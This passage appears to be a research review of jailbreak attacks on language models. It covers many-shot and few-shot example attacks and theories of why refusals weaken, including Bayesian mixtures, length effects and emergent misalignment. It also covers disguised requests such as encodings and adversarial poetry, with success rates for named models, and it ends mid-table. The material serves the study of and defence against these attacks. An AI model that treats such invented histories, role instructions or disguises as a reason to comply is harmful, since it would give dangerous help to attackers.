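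$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

This is almost the same as Wei and colleagues' formula, with $\beta$, the average evidence in a sentence, in place of $\Delta$. The theorem covers more than example attacks because the prompt can be any text typical of the bad part, not just requests and answers.

The split assumes little, since anyone can divide a model's training sources into a better-behaved group and a worse one, and the model's probabilities into matching parts. The argument depends on two assumptions about the bad part. First, it must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. Second, each new sentence it produces must distinguish it from the good part by at least $\beta$ on average, however much text came before. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version in which this distinction shrinks as the text grows.

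A developer could avoid this result by removing the bad part completely, which the argument does not rule out, or by making the context window too short for the required prompt. The theorem also concerns a model whose internals stay fixed while it runs. Wolf and colleagues mention limiting prompt length as a possible guardrail. They also recommend research on methods that adjust the model's internals during use.

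The argument extends to three other settings. A fixed safe text at the start of the prompt helps, but an attacker can overcome it by adding text in proportion to its length. In a real conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good part, so the user has to supply more text than in a single prompt. An invented history avoids this because the attacker also writes the assistant's replies. If the operator samples $n$ answers and shows only the best behaved, the attacker needs $\ln n / \beta$ more sentences, or about five for a hundred samples and $\beta = 1$.

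Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Because nobody knows how to extract a bad part from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to show an unwanted trait and used the copy instead. For one trait, the negative side of agreeableness, the chat model's predictions converged on the copy's as it read more of the copy's text. The convergence curve implied a turning point after about three sentences, and the chat model's behaviour did change at about that length. Across traits, they put $\ln(1/\lambda)$ between 18 and 30. This corresponds to a starting share between roughly one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, so ordinary testing would almost never reveal the behaviour.

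These estimates are only as accurate as the copy. They also concern personality traits, which a model can express in any sentence, so they may not hold for hazardous instructions. In the same tests, the estimate of $\beta$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for the version before refusal training. Refusal training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also separate it more sharply from good behaviour, so that each sentence of evidence for it counts for more. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

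### A curve derived from Bayes' rule

Both theorems give an amount of text that is enough, but neither predicts the whole curve that testers measure. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives such a curve. It models a learner that has a fixed set of tasks, a prior for each task, and the probability of each possible example under each task. After every example, the learner multiplies each task's weight by the probability that the task gave to that example, then rescales the weights to add up to one. It predicts the next example by averaging the tasks' predictions using the current weights.

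If all the examples are equally informative, the repeated multiplication becomes a power. For a harmful behaviour $H$ and a safe one $S$, the probability that the next answer matches the harmful examples is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_H\, p_H^{\kappa n + 1} + \rho_S\, p_S^{\kappa n + 1}}{\rho_H\, p_H^{\kappa n} + \rho_S\, p_S^{\kappa n}}$$

The priors on the harmful and safe behaviours are $\rho_H$ and $\rho_S$. A harmful answer has probability $p_H$ under the harmful behaviour and a much lower probability, $p_S$, under the safe one. The constant $\kappa$ lets an example count as more or less than one full step of learning, since examples vary in length and informativeness.

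As a hypothetical case, let the harmful prior be 0.001, $p_H = 0.9$, $p_S = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 1$. The probability of a harmful answer is 5% with no examples, 7% with one, 26% with two and 78% with three, then levels off just below 90%. The prior determines where the rise begins, $\kappa \ln(p_H/p_S)$ plays the role of $\Delta$ and determines how steep the rise is, and $p_H$ sets the ceiling.

Developers can use this separation to test what refusal training changes. If it changes only the prior, it delays the rise but does not change the ceiling. If it also lowers $p_H$, the model has lost some of its ability to produce the harmful answer, and no number of examples will fully restore that ability.

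Arora and colleagues first tried the formula on small models whose training data they controlled. Five artificial processes, each with its own rules for producing strings of symbols, generated equal shares of the data. The models had between 1 and 16 layers and at most 114 million weights, and those with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. The fitted priors came out roughly equal, matching the shares in the training data. Researchers can't run this check on a commercial model, because nobody knows how much of its training text shows each kind of behaviour.

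The team then fine-tuned the small models on the output of one process and used examples to bring back the other four. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other processes nearly intact. Past a certain amount, the prior moved abruptly to the favoured process, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point. A second training method, direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one text of a pair over the other, altered the models' knowledge of every process, including the favoured one, and all the formulas then fitted less well. So whether training merely moves the prior depends on the method and amount of training.

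The next table compares the Bayesian formula with the two power laws of Anil and colleagues and a plain S-shaped logistic curve. Each number is a typical error divided by the average measured probability, so lower is better. For the extrapolation test, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest.

| Formula | Small models, whole curve | Small models, extrapolation | Seven real models |
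|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Modified power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian formula was best at extrapolation on the small models, but the four formulas were nearly equal on whole curves. The real models came from the Gemma and Llama families and had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. They were tested on two reasoning benchmarks, three personality tests and an attack with examples from HarmBench, and most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula's advantage is therefore that its constants have a meaning, which depends on the theory being true.

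Arora and colleagues used the fitted constants to compare two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters: Base, which has no instruction training, and Instruct, which does. The same reservation applies to this comparison. Instruct had lower priors for the HarmBench answers and for all three unwanted personalities, but in both versions the probability of the harmful behaviour still climbed to its maximum as examples accumulated. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction training mainly changed how probable the harmful behaviour was at the start, rather than the model's knowledge of it. They suggest this may be because developers use much less computing for instruction training than for the original training. The comparison covers one pair of same-sized models from 2024, so it can't settle how newer refusal training works.

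### Why the decline is gradual

A mixture of two behaviours predicts the wrong shape of curve. In the table of weights above, the harmful source's weight rises from 13% to 96% within five examples. Suppose the forbidden answer is one word that the harmful source always gives and the safe source never does. If the harmful source starts with a share of 0.001 and $\Delta = 1$, the negative log-likelihood of that answer falls from 5.9 with one example to 4.9 with two, 3.0 with four, 0.29 with eight and 0.0001 with sixteen. Successive doublings of the number of examples divide it by about 1.2, 1.7, 10 and 2,600, whereas under a power law with no floor every doubling would divide it by the same number.

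The success rates on Claude 2.0 raise the same difficulty. On deceptive requests, going from 16 to 32 examples multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by 3.6, but going from 64 to 128 multiplied them by only 1.8. If every example carried equal evidence, the second increase, which added four times as many examples, would have multiplied the odds by about 170.

Averaging may explain part of this gap. A success rate combines many requests, and if each one switches suddenly at a different number of examples, the average rises gradually. But nobody has shown that the switching points of real requests are spread in the way a power law requires.

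Another fix changes how evidence accumulates. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two behaviours but makes the log odds grow in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the evidence grows with the square root of $N$, so doubling it takes four times as many examples. The model's behaviour then changes slowly at first, changes quickly near the halfway point and levels off, but the whole change can take a hundred examples or more.

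Bigelow and colleagues also tested whether priors and evidence act separately. Besides adding examples, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state to push it towards a trait. In their theory, steering changes the prior, so it should shift the learning curve by a predictable amount. They measured yes/no answers from the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of personality questions, including psychopathy and narcissism. They fitted the theory at some steering strengths and used it to predict the answers at others. The correlation between predicted and measured answers was 0.98.

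Two very different interventions combined as the theory predicted, which supports the account better than another close fit to a single curve would. But Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, and personality questions have one-word answers. The discount on later examples is also an addition to the theory, since Bayes' rule gives independent examples equal weight. It may arise because the examples partly repeat one another or because the model uses long prompts imperfectly.

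### Ordinary learning and induction heads

A mechanism with no hypotheses or priors can also produce a power law. Anil and colleagues looked for such a mechanism because harmless tasks had produced curves of the same shape as the attack. They warn that if the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, a developer may struggle to disable the attack without damaging in-context learning.

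Induction heads are probably part of how a model uses the examples in its prompt. They are a type of attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence.

Anil and colleagues studied a simplified model that includes this behaviour as a special case. When the prompt pairs English words with French ones and ends in "window:", the early layers collect information about each pair at its last token. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all those tokens and averages their information. The remaining layers use the average to complete "window:".

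The average varies by chance when there are few examples, but it approaches its long-run value as $n$ grows, with typical errors proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the expected result, leaving a remainder proportional to $1/n$. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of −1. Attention to the marker at the start of the text adds another term proportional to $1/n$, because that marker receives a smaller share of the head's attention as the prompt gets longer.

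In the Bayesian account, evidence accumulates, so a hundred examples push the odds further than ten. In the averaging model, additional examples only make the average more exact, so the hundredth matters less than the tenth. This explains the gradual curve without a special discount. It does not explain why larger models learn at a faster rate, because the averaging model's exponent is the same for every size. Anil and colleagues left testing this mechanism in real models to later work.

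The shape of the curve alone cannot show which of the two theories is right. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian reading but do not prove that language models are Bayesian learners, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

Measurements inside a model could help test the Bayesian account. Anil and colleagues found that a model's internal state at unfamiliar speaker labels shifted after only a few exchanges, even when the labels were unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange" and the assistant spoke first. The model was therefore working out who was speaking from the content, as expected under the Bayesian account. However, the experiment looked at labels and did not track how a refusal weakens inside the model as harmful examples accumulate.

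### When narrow examples change unrelated answers

If the model treats examples as evidence about the assistant's character, they should also change its answers to unrelated requests. A few reckless answers about money might lead to reckless answers about health or friendship. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first observed it after fine-tuning models on narrow sets of harmful answers.

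In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with examples in the prompt. They gave a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, and then asked it 64 questions on other topics. The advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users in one condition and as excerpts from documents to consult in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies, and human raters who did not know which condition each reply came from confirmed the difference between the two conditions.

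The advice led to more misaligned replies when it appeared as an assistant's answers than when it appeared as documents, which had almost no effect. The difference was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports, and it appeared in all ten sets of examples. It remained after Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or illegality. With the finance examples, 28.6% of the replies to the remaining 35 questions were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for documents. The model given the reckless answers as examples responded to a question about loneliness after a move abroad by recommending that the person cut off their social support.

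These results fit the Bayesian account well in one respect, because an assistant's past answers, unlike an article it reads, are evidence about the assistant. But that distinction is an addition to the account, since treating text as a mixture of sources doesn't explain how a model tells a demonstration from a quotation.

A further experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that the model is following instructions. Liu and colleagues presented harmful and safe documents either neutrally or with a request to continue in the same manner. Harmful documents with the request produced 54.3% misaligned replies in both subjects. Without the request they produced 1.4% or less, and safe documents produced none in either case. A model that simply follows instructions would show the same pattern, because only the request paired with harmful documents asks for harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues accept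 that this explanation is possible and do not claim to have identified a single internal mechanism.

Models also differed widely. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap than Gemini, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker one on a test with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several openly available Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Without an independent measurement of the harmful prior, the Bayesian account could explain any unaffected model by assuming that its prior is very small.

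Gemini's own result is the hardest to reconcile with this account. Its gap on the finance examples was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. If the mixture contained only one harmful and one safe source, more harmful examples could only increase the weight of the harmful one. Explaining the reversal requires at least one more source, such as an assistant that has noticed the pattern and declines to continue it.

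## The rival explanation: long prompts weaken refusals by themselves

The Bayesian account and the averaging model both attribute the weakening of refusals to the content of the examples. But each added example also makes the prompt longer, so an experiment that only adds examples can't separate the effect of content from the effect of length. A model that complies after 256 harmful exchanges may be responding to their content, or it may handle any 70,000-token prompt badly.

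Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that prompt length is the main factor in whether a many-shot attack works, and that harmless or even meaningless text can replace the harmful examples. If they are right, a filter that searches prompts for harmful examples would miss attacks that use other text instead.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ most clearly when prompts have equal length and different content.

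| Text before the real request | If the model infers which assistant it is | If length alone weakens refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with answers | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken |
| Harmless requests with answers | Little change, or stronger refusals | Refusals weaken just as much |
| Filler with no requests or answers | No change | Refusals weaken just as much |

The middle row is the least certain. A careful assistant and a reckless one would both name the capital of France, so an example of that answer is no evidence for either. But a model might infer more crudely from harmless examples that the assistant answers whatever anyone asks. Those examples would then weaken refusals too, and a looser form of the inference account would still hold. Filler is a cleaner test because it contains no examples of an assistant's behavior.

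### How Kim and colleagues tested it

Each prompt had an opening instruction, a body of text that filled some or all of the context window, and a request the model should refuse. The main tests covered six open models with context windows of about 128,000 tokens: Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

The team tested candidate requests on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o with an ordinary instruction and no examples, and dropped any that received an answer. Fifty clearly harmful requests remained, so each one counts for two percentage points. The team ran every condition five times, each time with the examples in a different order. GPT-4o judged the replies, after reaching 96% accuracy on a sample of 500.

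The team used three sets of harmful exchanges to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their length. One set had 128 examples of about 1,000 tokens each, another had 512 of about 250, and the third had 2,048 of about 64, so each complete set filled the context window. Other sets contained examples on a single harmful topic, harmless questions and answers, or an equal mixture of harmful and harmless ones. For filler, the team used essays by the programmer Paul Graham and "lorem ipsum", meaningless placeholder Latin, which they formatted both as prose and as mock questions and answers.

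There were also three opening instructions. One described an ordinary helpful chatbot. The other two were meant to undermine safety. One of these gave the model a role in which its rules supposedly no longer applied, and the other was a publicly available jailbreak.

### Success fell and rose again

With the hostile instructions, the success rate typically rose over the first few examples and then fell as the prompt grew. In some models it rose again near the end of the context window. With the role instruction, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 3% of requests when given no examples and 49% when given two harmful ones. The rate stayed at 4% or below between 16 and 256 examples, then reached 85% at 512. A power law doesn't predict the fall in the middle, and Kim and colleagues take it as a sign that something besides in-context learning affects the success rate.

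The next table gives the success rate on this model, in percent, for harmful examples of different sizes.

| Approximate prompt length in tokens | 1,000-token examples | 250-token examples | 64-token examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61 | 34 | 73 |
| 8,000 | 6 | 2 | 68 |
| 16,000 | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| 64,000 | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| 128,000 | 88 | 85 | 80 |

The bottom row supports the case for length, since 128 long examples did about as well as 2,048 short ones. The middle rows count against it, since at 8,000 tokens 128 short examples succeeded 68% of the time and eight long ones 6%. Kim and colleagues say that the density of examples affects only when the decline begins, but that shift matters at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, where the model complied more than half the time with the short examples and rarely with the long ones.

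### Harmless and meaningless text

The content of the prompt mattered less than earlier work had suggested, and harmful examples sometimes weakened refusals less than harmless ones. Llama 3.1 70B complied with about 90% of the harmful requests after eight harmless exchanges, 61% after eight exchanges of placeholder text, and 4% after eight harmful exchanges. The success rates with full or nearly full context windows, again with the role instruction, were as follows, in percent.

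| Model | Harmful examples | Half harmful | Harmless examples | Placeholder exchanges | Essays | Placeholder prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87 | 50 | 71 | 10 | 68 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85 | 68 | 33 | 76 | 15 | 95 |

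Meaningless prose weakened refusals more than harmful examples did in five of the six models, which is hard to explain if a prompt works only by giving the model evidence about an assistant. But length alone doesn't explain the results any better. Three of the models never exceeded 13%, whatever text filled the context window. In Llama 3.1 70B, essays produced 15% and placeholder prose 95% at almost the same length. Kim and colleagues write that harmless examples were consistently more effective than harmful ones in the Llama models, but their table shows that harmful examples were far more effective for the 70B model at full length.

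The early results are even harder to attribute to length. A single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the 70B model's rate from 3% to 83%. An exchange that short doesn't strain any context window, so it must have worked through its content or format, in combination with the hostile instruction.

Training against many-shot attacks may explain this result. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones, as the inference account predicts. The instruction-tuned version resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so a run of harmful exchanges may now make the model more likely to refuse, while harmless text does not. That would also account for the dip in the middle of the curve, though Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

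The content of the prompt clearly mattered for Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested with its safety filters off. The success rate was 31% with 512 harmful examples, 3% with one harmless exchange repeated 512 times, and below 1% with the longest essay prompts.

### The disagreement over topic

Anil and colleagues found that varied examples worked where examples on one mismatched topic failed, but Kim and colleagues did not reproduce this. On Llama 3.1 70B at full length, examples only about crime succeeded every time, varied examples 85% of the time, and examples only about discrimination 43% of the time.

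The example sets may explain the difference. Kim's team took its main harmful sets from public collections, whereas Anil's team had a model without refusal training write new ones. Kim's team suggests that the attack may depend on harmful patterns that are new to the model. Safety training may well have included the public collections.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* supports Anil's team. With the number of examples fixed, drawing them from eight harmful categories instead of one raised the success rate of text attacks from 26% to 42% on GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% on Gemini-3.5. Those attacks also used perturbed inputs, so the experiment doesn't exactly repeat either earlier test.

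Some of Kim's curves are too erratic to support a conclusion about topic. With examples about privacy, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 84% of requests after four examples, none after eight, all after 256, and none with a full context window. Neither explanation predicts these swings. The five runs differed only in the order of the examples, so the small error bars don't show how much the result would change with other examples or requests.

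### What the hostile instruction did

Kim's team compared the three instructions using harmful examples, then kept the role instruction for later experiments because it produced the clearest rise, fall and second rise. The prompts used to compare harmful, harmless and meaningless text therefore also told the model that its rules did not apply. These comparisons show that harmless text can help an existing jailbreak, but not that long harmless prompts defeat refusals on their own.

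With the ordinary instruction, no model exceeded 10% at any length up to 256 harmful examples. With 512, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 92%, Llama 3.1 70B reached 78%, and Qwen 2.5 14B reached 22%, while the other three models stayed between 0 and 4%.

The jump in the two weakest models is the study's best evidence for the length explanation. The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 70B went from 4% to 78% in one doubling of the prompt, after several doublings that had changed almost nothing. If the examples worked by gradually accumulating evidence, the rate should have risen more steadily, and the jump came just as the prompt filled the context window. It is less clear what failed in the model, because the judge's instructions focused on whether it had accepted or rejected the request. A confused reply that never refused could count as a success even if it was useless.

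On Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as examples were added to the prompt, while the attack's success rate stayed near zero. Kim and colleagues therefore distrust negative log-likelihood as a measure, since it tends to fall in longer prompts anyway. Anil's team would read the same curve as a refusal weakening before the success rate shows it. Choosing between these readings requires measuring the likelihood of the same harmful answer after harmless text of equal length.

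Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded on most requests to Llama 3.1 8B, though with a different set of requests and a different judge, so the near-zero success rate is not a fixed property of the model either.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel (2026) tested this more directly in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* and left out the hostile instruction. They mixed harmful and harmless exchanges in the prompt, capped each exchange at 2,000 characters, and tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two different samples of examples.

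They first held the total number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the share that were harmful. If only the prompt's length or the examples' compliance mattered, this share would make no difference. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally complied more as the harmful share rose. GPT-OSS 20B rarely complied at any share.

Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones in front of them, which made the prompt longer without moving the harmful examples away from the request. They fitted the results with

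$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b + 1)$$

where $P$ is the probability of compliance, and $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A negative $\beta_2$ means that harmless examples strengthen refusals. The last column below converts each estimate into the effect of adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt that had none.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
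|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Two models therefore refused more often when the prompt was longer, the opposite of what we would expect if length alone weakened refusals. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless answers reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. Llama 3.1 8B is the most informative case, because harmless exchanges weakened its refusals in Kim's tests but strengthened them in these tests. The most obvious difference is the hostile instruction, though the requests and judges also differed.

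The looser version of the inference account, in which a model learns that the assistant answers everything, also has some support. An early version of OLMo, fine-tuned only on sample conversations, complied more often when harmless examples were added ($\beta_2 = 0.092$). After direct preference optimisation, the effect was no longer detectable. This comparison covers only the OLMo family because no other developer had released the intermediate versions it needs.

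The order of the examples also affected compliance. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Both arrangements had the same content and length, so length can't explain the difference. Simple Bayesian updating can't explain it either, because it gives the same result in any order. Both accounts need the added assumption that recent text has more influence.

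### Long prompts without examples

If length alone weakens refusals, they should also fail in long prompts that contain no example attack. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) included a control condition that placed one plainly stated harmful request inside a long text and ended with a neutral question about the material. Across 15 models and 100 requests, the average share of safe outcomes was 100% with no surrounding text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000.

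The average hides a clear failure by Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. An outcome counted as unsafe only if the reply fully served the harmful request, so these figures don't capture partial help. Models refused much less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces, but that happened even without a long text, so it is a separate weakness.

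Models did worse on *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark built for long prompts. It tested 16 models on 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words, and most had safety rates below 55%. These scores don't show that length was the cause, since the tasks may be hard at any length. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the cause in a separate project also called *LongSafety*. They trained models on safety data with long contexts, and on the same questions and answers with the contexts removed. The shortened data improved safety on long prompts less than the full data did, even when combined with ordinary long-text training. Refusals learned in short conversations therefore carried over to long prompts only in part, at least in the small open models of that period.

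### Agents and long conversations

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by calling software tools, and its context fills up as it goes. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated material.

As prompts grew longer, refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until it neared the end of its context window. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half its starting rate according to the results section.

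The agents also became less able to do the work. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens. Grok's performance on harmful tasks also fell sharply, so refusing less often did not lead it to complete more of them. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals in other models. They suggest this may be because developers train models mostly on shorter sequences, which would leave the models unfamiliar with every aspect of very long tasks, including when to refuse.

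Refusals weaken more steadily in long conversations with a hostile user, but there the content changes along with the length. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had at first refused. The share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% by turn 11. After 30 to 40 turns, the user's messages had become less harmful, but the models' replies had not recovered. The models' earlier concessions were still in the context and could act much like the compliant answers in a few-shot or many-shot attack. The study does not claim that accumulated context is the only cause.

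### How both can be true

Nothing forces a choice between the explanations. One simple way to combine them is to let length and content each add something to the log odds of a harmful answer:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + f(\text{length}) + g(\text{content})$$

Here $a$ is the model's starting point. Under the pure length explanation $g$ is zero, and under the pure inference account $f$ is zero. Dai and Patel's results rule out $g = 0$ for most of the models they tested, because compliance changed with the mixture and order of examples at a fixed length. Fu's control suggests that $f$ is small for most recent models up to 64,000 tokens, but substantial for Gemini 3 Flash. Kim's results with the ordinary instruction suggest that $f$ rises abruptly in some older models as the context window fills.

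The sum is still too simple, because the parts interact. Harmless exchanges made a hostile instruction more effective in Kim's tests but made harmful examples less effective in Dai and Patel's, so $g$ depends on what else the prompt contains.

Prompt length is least convincing as an explanation for few-shot attacks. Twenty short exchanges worked against the GPT-4 of 2023, in prompts much shorter than those models now routinely process. The explanation is strongest for prompts that nearly fill the context window, where success rates alone don't show whether the model has learned to comply or has lost track of the text.

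## What semantic, logical and wordplay disguises add

A disguise is a rewording, argument or code that hides what a request asks for but still lets the model figure it out. It changes the request itself, unlike an attack that relies on examples, and it can work without any examples.

Surveys of jailbreaks put disguises and worked examples in separate categories. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists "prompt rewriting" apart from attacks that use a prompt's context. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls rewriting the more flexible method because it requires no demonstrations. Attackers can also combine the two, which makes it hard to tell what the examples contribute.

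### Three kinds of disguise

Suppose an operator tells an office assistant never to reveal which cupboard holds the biscuits.

A semantic disguise keeps the meaning of a request but changes its wording, style or frame. For example, the user might ask for a short story in which a hungry clerk finds the biscuits in this office.

A logical disguise makes the forbidden answer look like the conclusion of an argument or the solution of a puzzle. The user might list the cupboards, say what some of them contain, and ask which one could still hold biscuits.

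A wordplay disguise works on letters, spelling or codes. The user might ask the plain question but scramble the letters of "biscuits".

One way to distinguish semantic disguises from wordplay is by whether making the disguise requires understanding the request. A translator or a poet has to understand a sentence to rewrite it, but a simple program can scramble its letters without using their meaning. Translation is therefore a semantic disguise, although it changes nearly every letter, and so is replacing a sensitive word with a synonym.

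Many real cases combine these disguises. A rhyming riddle about the cupboard is both semantic and logical. A word cut into pieces for the model to join is wordplay, and it is also logical if the model has to solve clues to find the pieces. A user who asks for only the first letter of a secret password disguises the answer more than the request, but this still counts as wordplay because it works on letters.

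A claimed purpose, such as "I am checking the stock for the caterers", gives the model a reason to answer. It is not a disguise by this definition if the question about the biscuits follows in plain words, because the request is not hidden.

The definition also requires that the model can recover the request. If it can't, the attack has failed, whatever the model replies. A very obscure disguise also makes results harder for testers to judge, because a vague answer to a vague metaphor may not be a failure of refusal.

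### Why a model can understand a request and still not refuse it

The standard explanation comes from *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). (This is Alexander Wei, not the Wei whose team named the In-Context Attack.) A model first learns many ways of reading and writing from an enormous and varied body of text, but its refusal training uses a much smaller and narrower set of requests. It can therefore understand some phrasings that it hasn't learned to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call this mismatched generalisation, because the model's understanding extends to more new inputs than its refusals do.

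If this explanation is right, a weak model should fail to understand a coded request, and a stronger one should understand it but refuse less reliably than if the request were in plain language. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested this in spring 2023 with 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They sorted every reply by hand and counted those that neither refused nor gave a harmful answer on the topic as unclear. The table gives percentages.

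| Model and disguise | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no disguise | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, common text encoding | 3 | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4, common text encoding | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude v1.3, common text encoding | 38 | 56 | 6 |
| GPT-4, letter-substitution code | 16 | 22 | 62 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoding, which protected it from the attack. GPT-4 understood the encoding, answered about a third of the requests and refused the rest, so its refusals partly carried over to encoded text.

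Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt acknowledge that the evidence for the explanation is indirect, because they could not see the companies' training data. The explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, since one can say that refusal training must have missed any disguise that works. The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is more convincing because its results could have contradicted the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the idea for newer training methods and adds that limited safety data encourages overfitting, in which a model learns the particular patterns in its training examples instead of the general rule.

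Logical disguises probably also exploit a second weakness, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and completing tasks, but also for refusing harmful requests. A puzzle gives the model a task that looks legitimate, so the two goals conflict.

The mismatch can also occur between a model and a separate filter that checks its messages. If the filter is a less capable model, it may miss a harmful message written in a code that the main model reads easily. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt conclude that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

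### Requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a purely semantic disguise, rewriting harmful requests as poems. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* covers 25 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt was sent once, with no earlier conversation and with the provider's default safety settings.

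In the smaller of the study's two parts, the team wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and the loss of human control over AI. On average, the models gave unsafe replies to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20, GPT-5 answered two, and GPT-5 nano answered none. The team reports no results for the same requests in prose, so these figures have no control group. With only 20 poems, each one also moves a model's score by five percentage points.

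The larger part of the study compared poems directly with the prompts they were based on. The team took 1,200 English prompts covering 12 kinds of harm from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them in verse. Across all models, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 8.08% for the original prompts to 43.07% for the poems. The next table shows the rates by developer, in percent.

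| Developer | Prose | Verse | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | 62.2 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | 56.9 |
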